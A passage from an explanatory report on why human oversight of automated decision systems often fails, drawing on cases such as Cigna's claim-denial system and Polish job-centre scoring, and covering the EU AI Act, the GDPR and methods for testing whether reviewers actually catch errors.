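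Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete", that the system speeds up payment, and that it was incorrect to say doctors reject claims without examining them. In its answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on their claims broke federal benefits law.

Under the patients' health plans, a medical director was supposed to decide whether care was medically necessary. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), rejected Cigna's argument that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court added that, as alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even provide oversight.

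At that stage the court had to treat the patients' allegations as true, so its ruling doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked. It also dismissed part of the case, including three patients' challenges to PxDx, because Cigna's evidence showed that the system hadn't handled their claims. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

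### Overrides that staff could make but rarely did

From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, based on 24 pieces of data such as age, gender, disability and answers to a computer-based interview. The group determined what help a person could apply for. About 30 percent of people were in the group with the most serious difficulties, and local job centres had little to offer them.

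Staff could reject the computer's choice, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they did so in just under one case in 100. The main reason for the low rate was that they had no time to consider the decision in detail, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they worried about scrutiny from higher authorities.

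The figure puts an upper limit on the share of errors staff caught. If the system was wrong 10 percent of the time and staff overrode 1 percent of its results, they caught at most a tenth of its errors. But AlgorithmWatch gives no error rate for the Polish system, and people could reasonably disagree about which group someone belonged in. The override rate may also understate the staff's influence, because some offices treated the score as one part of a broader assessment and some staff adjusted results to suit the person. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, found that policy, organisation, professional roles and technology all affected how caseworkers oversaw it.

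The system ended because of pressure from outside the job centres. Poland's state auditors found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the human rights commissioner challenged it in court. In *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the Polish Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the system breached the constitution because parliament, not the government, should have decided what data it used. The ruling did not depend on whether staff could review the system's results. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

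### Blame without control

A reviewer who can do little to prevent an error may still be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest the machine takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

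In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The crash is a difficult example because the driver was partly at fault, but her job was to monitor a car that seldom required her to intervene, a task people do badly. US accident investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time, but also that Uber hadn't done enough to detect or prevent such distraction. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

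If the Nevada agency disciplined a referee for overlooking a letter that was in neither the draft nor the file, it would punish the wrong person and probably leave the fault uncorrected. The EDPS recommends asking why the system and its procedures allowed a mistake before asking why the person didn't stop it.

Fear of blame may also make reviewers more passive. A reviewer who wrongly overrides the system cannot blame the system for the mistake, as they could if they had wrongly followed it. The Polish staff's worries about their supervisors fit this pattern.

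### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS's 2025 report lists twelve assumptions that lead organisations and lawmakers to expect too much of human oversight. They cover the technology, how people interact with it, and how people behave.

| Mistaken assumption | What happened in a case the EDPS cites |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
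| It will hand unusual cases to a person | A British symptom checker failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Radiologists followed wrong ratings of mammograms |
| Decisions aren't automated if a person supervises | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool's predictions of reoffending |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | The exam regulator Ofqual's advisers couldn't change how it used its grading algorithm |
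| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the nose down |
| Reviewers have workable ways to override | Polish job centre staff had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when simple explanations accompanied wrong advice |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | IBM's cancer treatment adviser recommended unsafe treatments that many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge |
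| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in using a domestic violence risk score |
| Reviewers are able to do it | The Uber safety driver didn't react in time |
| Reviewers have the right intentions | Australian welfare staff, under pressure to meet volume targets, issued automated debt notices without proper review |

The EDPS chose cases in which something went wrong, so the list shows how oversight can fail but not how often. Some cases also fit several assumptions. The Australian staff worked under targets that rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy, so better-motivated people in the same jobs might have done little better.

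Most of the EDPS's remedies are therefore the organisation's responsibility. It recommends enough time for each review, stable working conditions, training that includes examples of the system's failures, and protection for people who override the system. These are recommendations for good practice, and the EDPS states that it is not offering a legal interpretation.

### What the law expects a reviewer to understand

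Some laws require human oversight as a safeguard. Others impose extra duties on decisions made without human involvement, which gives organisations a reason to claim that their staff are involved. The legal tests therefore have to distinguish between staff who are really involved in a decision and staff who only sign it off.

#### The EU's AI Act

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reproduce the full text of Article 14, the Act's main provision on human oversight. Companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. "As appropriate and proportionate", the reviewers must be able to:

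- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

None of this requires a reviewer to know how a model computes its answer. A referee who knew that the drafting tool sometimes overlooks documents, and how to check for this, would come closer to meeting the standard than one who understood neural networks but didn't know when this tool fails.

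A supplier could meet the requirement that reviewers remain aware of automation bias without making them any better at resisting it. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals who were warned that the system might lead to discrimination still followed it as often as they followed a fair one.

According to VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a minimum catch rate.

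The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if the check is considered disproportionate, although a false match can do serious harm in those settings.

These duties don't yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

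A European standard, EN 18229-1, is supposed to turn Article 14 into engineering and management measures, including the skills a reviewer needs. In February 2026, VDE, a German technology association, described it as still under development. Under the Act, a supplier is presumed to comply if it follows a standard the EU has formally adopted for the purpose. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a company could justify almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible.

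#### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Even when a company relies on a contract or consent, people can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

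Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a person's involvement takes a decision out of this category only if it is more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. On this reading, reviewers need to understand the case well enough to reach a different conclusion, but the guidelines don't require them to understand the software.

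In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. The case involved SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. Had the court agreed, each company could have said the other was responsible, and the applicant would have lost the law's protection.

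Under this ruling, a loan officer's signature doesn't make a decision human if the score practically determines the answer. But the court didn't set a threshold for when a lender "draws strongly" on a score. A bank might follow a score in 99 percent of cases because its staff accept it without thinking, or because they check each case carefully and the score is nearly always right. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22, mainly to clarify when companies may use automated decisions.

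#### Britain and California

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act generally allows such decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data, but people must be able to obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rules took effect in February 2026.

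The Act doesn't define "meaningful" involvement, but it lets ministers specify what counts. Organisations must consider how far profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, determined the decision. The Act sets no explicit requirement for what the reviewer must understand.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply when a business makes a significant decision, such as one about a job or a loan, without human involvement. To count as involved, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

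The rules don't cover public agencies, but the Nevada referee is still a useful test case. The referee heard the evidence and can change the ruling, so most of the requirements seem easy to meet. It is harder to judge whether the referee knows how to interpret the output when the output is ordinary English. A referee can understand every word of the draft without knowing that the tool sometimes overlooks documents. If California's regulator decides that being able to read a draft counts as knowing how to interpret it, that requirement adds little when the tool is a language model.

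### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse.

Governments recognise that algorithms can be inaccurate, unfair or inflexible, so these policies let agencies use them on condition that a person oversees the results. Green argues that people can't reliably provide this oversight, because they follow bad advice, override good advice and often fail to notice whether the advice is good or bad. If this is true, oversight doesn't reliably prevent the harms that justified requiring it.

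The policies still make flawed systems look acceptable by adding a reviewer. Agencies can then adopt systems they might otherwise have had trouble defending, and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green concludes that institutions should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should be able to review both before the agency adopts the system.

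The premise about human ability is too strong as a general claim. Radiologists worked well with AI in the Swedish breast-screening trial, and people in several experiments caught a large share of errors when they had the right evidence. The research supports a weaker premise, that an agency can't assume its reviewers will catch errors just because they are qualified and allowed to object. This weaker premise is enough to support Green's conclusion about evidence.

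The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because it holds only if agencies would have rejected or improved some systems had they been unable to promise human oversight. The allegations against Cigna fit the claim well, since state rules required a doctor's signature for a medical denial. But some agencies might have adopted the same systems without any reviewer, and in those cases the oversight rule did not cause the harm.

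#### What review does besides catching errors

Some defenders of human review reply that its value doesn't depend only on accuracy. A person who loses their income may reasonably want someone to listen to them and take responsibility for the decision, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. This appeal to dignity supports the hearing in the cook's case, where the referee listens to her, but gives little support to a doctor signing 50 denials at once, because the patients never get to speak to anyone.

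Human review also lets people contest decisions. Unlike a routine check, an appeal involves the person affected, who has a strong reason to look for errors and may have information the system lacked. The physician with the vitamin D deficiency eventually won on appeal. But Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 would stand whether they were right or wrong. Appeals can therefore supplement review of the original decisions but can't replace it.

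Another reply is that someone has to be accountable. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, accepts this for AI systems that write and test software, but doesn't hold the person approving individual actions accountable. Ghanem argues that the accountable person should decide what the system is supposed to do, accept the remaining risks and have the power to stop it. This would shift responsibility from people like the Polish clerks towards those who chose the system, which is compatible with Green's proposal.

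#### Whether better design answers Green

The remaining reply is that oversight fails because organisations design it badly. The EDPS presents legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that reviewers may be mistaken or biased. Laux would rotate people through oversight roles, have several people decide together, limit each body's powers and let those affected go to court. Organisations would also have to justify using the system and publish the results of testing their oversight.

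Laux and Green start from different positions, but both want a justification and evidence. They disagree mainly about what should happen until the evidence is available. Green would keep the system out of use until the agency can show that oversight works. That is sensible for a new fraud detector that could wrongly accuse thousands of people. It is less clearly right when the existing process is also doing harm, as in Nevada, where more than 40,000 appeals were waiting at one point. A fair test would compare the proposed system and its reviewers with the process they would replace.

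### How to test whether review works

Langer and colleagues describe a range of compliance tests, from simple checklists to experiments with the people who do the reviewing.

#### Checklists

An auditor might ask whether reviewers have had training, whether anyone has told them about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. These questions take little effort to ask and can expose an arrangement that cannot work, such as one where the reviewer can't change the result. But an insurer whose doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim could truthfully answer yes to all three. Adding more questions helps only if somebody knows which features of a review improve its results.

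#### Seeded errors

Airport security already tests its staff with seeded errors. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts fake threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught each one. The feedback also gives them practice and helps keep them alert.

A useful test needs a fair number of errors. If reviewers catch 60 percent in the long run, a test with 20 seeded errors could easily give a result anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. With 100, the range narrows to roughly 50 to 70 percent. At three minutes each, 100 extra cases would take five hours, which the agency in the earlier example could spare from its 60 reviewer hours a day. Inventing realistic errors and making sure that none of them ever takes effect would take more work.

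Adding all 100 seeded errors to one day's 1,200 random cases would raise the share of errors from 2 to 9.5 percent, and reviewers tend to catch more errors when errors are common. Spreading them over 20 working days would raise the share only to 2.4 percent. The agency should also seed cases that it knows are correct, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override them.

Reviewers may also be better at spotting invented errors than real ones. Ghanem proposes a ratio that can measure this:

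share of the system's own errors missed / share of independently seeded errors missed

If reviewers miss 20 percent of the seeded errors but 60 percent of the system's own, the ratio is 3, and the seeded test makes the review look much better than it is. To calculate the ratio, the agency has to find a good sample of real errors by some other means, such as a slower second review by experts.

#### Override rates

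Most organisations can easily count how often reviewers change an output. But Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that a high approval rate may mean either that the system is very good or that reviewers have no practical ability to judge independently, an arrangement they call "fictional human oversight". An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations 95 percent of the time. That figure alone can't show whether the system was very good or the police were unable to judge independently.

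Comparing the override rate with the system's known error rate helps, but it can mislead. Suppose the system is wrong in ten of 100 cases and the reviewer overrides ten. The reviewer may have caught all ten errors. But a reviewer who overrode ten cases at random would have the same override rate, and on average would correct one error and make nine right answers wrong, leaving 18 wrong decisions.

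Ghanem suggests that someone who never overrides a system with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing. A lack of overrides is a reasonable warning sign over thousands of cases but not over a hundred. If 0.5 percent of outputs are wrong, there is about a 61 percent chance that 100 cases contain no errors, so even a perfect reviewer would usually have nothing to override.

#### The reviewer's own answer first

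An organisation can also have reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's. Suppose reviewers initially disagree with the system in 15 percent of cases but override it in only 1 percent. They have accepted the system's decision in at least 14 of every 15 cases where they first disagreed, which the organisation could not learn from the override rate alone.

The drawback is time. If deciding a case from scratch takes 15 minutes instead of three, doing this for a random 60 of the day's 1,200 cases would use 15 of the 60 reviewer hours, 12 more than those cases normally take. The method also measures how much the system influences reviewers, not whether they were right to change their minds, so someone still has to establish the correct answer in at least some of the disputed cases.

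#### Experiments

In an experiment, an organisation can give comparable groups of reviewers different amounts of time, training or information, and measure their catch rates and false overrides. Of these methods, only an experiment can show that a particular change improved the review.

An experiment would need each group to judge about 150 wrong outputs to have a good chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 60 to 75 percent. If 30 percent of the test cases were wrong, each group would have to review 500 cases, which would take 25 hours. If only 2 percent were wrong, as in the agency's real work, each group would have to review 7,500 cases, which would take 375 hours. A practical experiment will therefore usually contain a far higher share of errors than the real job, and its results may overstate how many errors reviewers would catch there.

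Langer and colleagues add that such studies need specialists to design and interpret them, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them after changes to the system or staff. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the answers leave doubt. That would save small organisations some money, but a review that only looks good on the checklist could still go untested.

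#### Whether an override changes anything

A reviewer who catches errors in a test may still be unable to prevent them at work. An organisation can check this by following a sample of real overrides and recording how many took effect in time, how many a manager reversed, and what happened to the people who made them. Ghanem also recommends regular drills to time how long it takes to stop the system. In Poland, interviews with a few clerks who had tried to override a score might have revealed more about their authority than the rule that gave them the final say.
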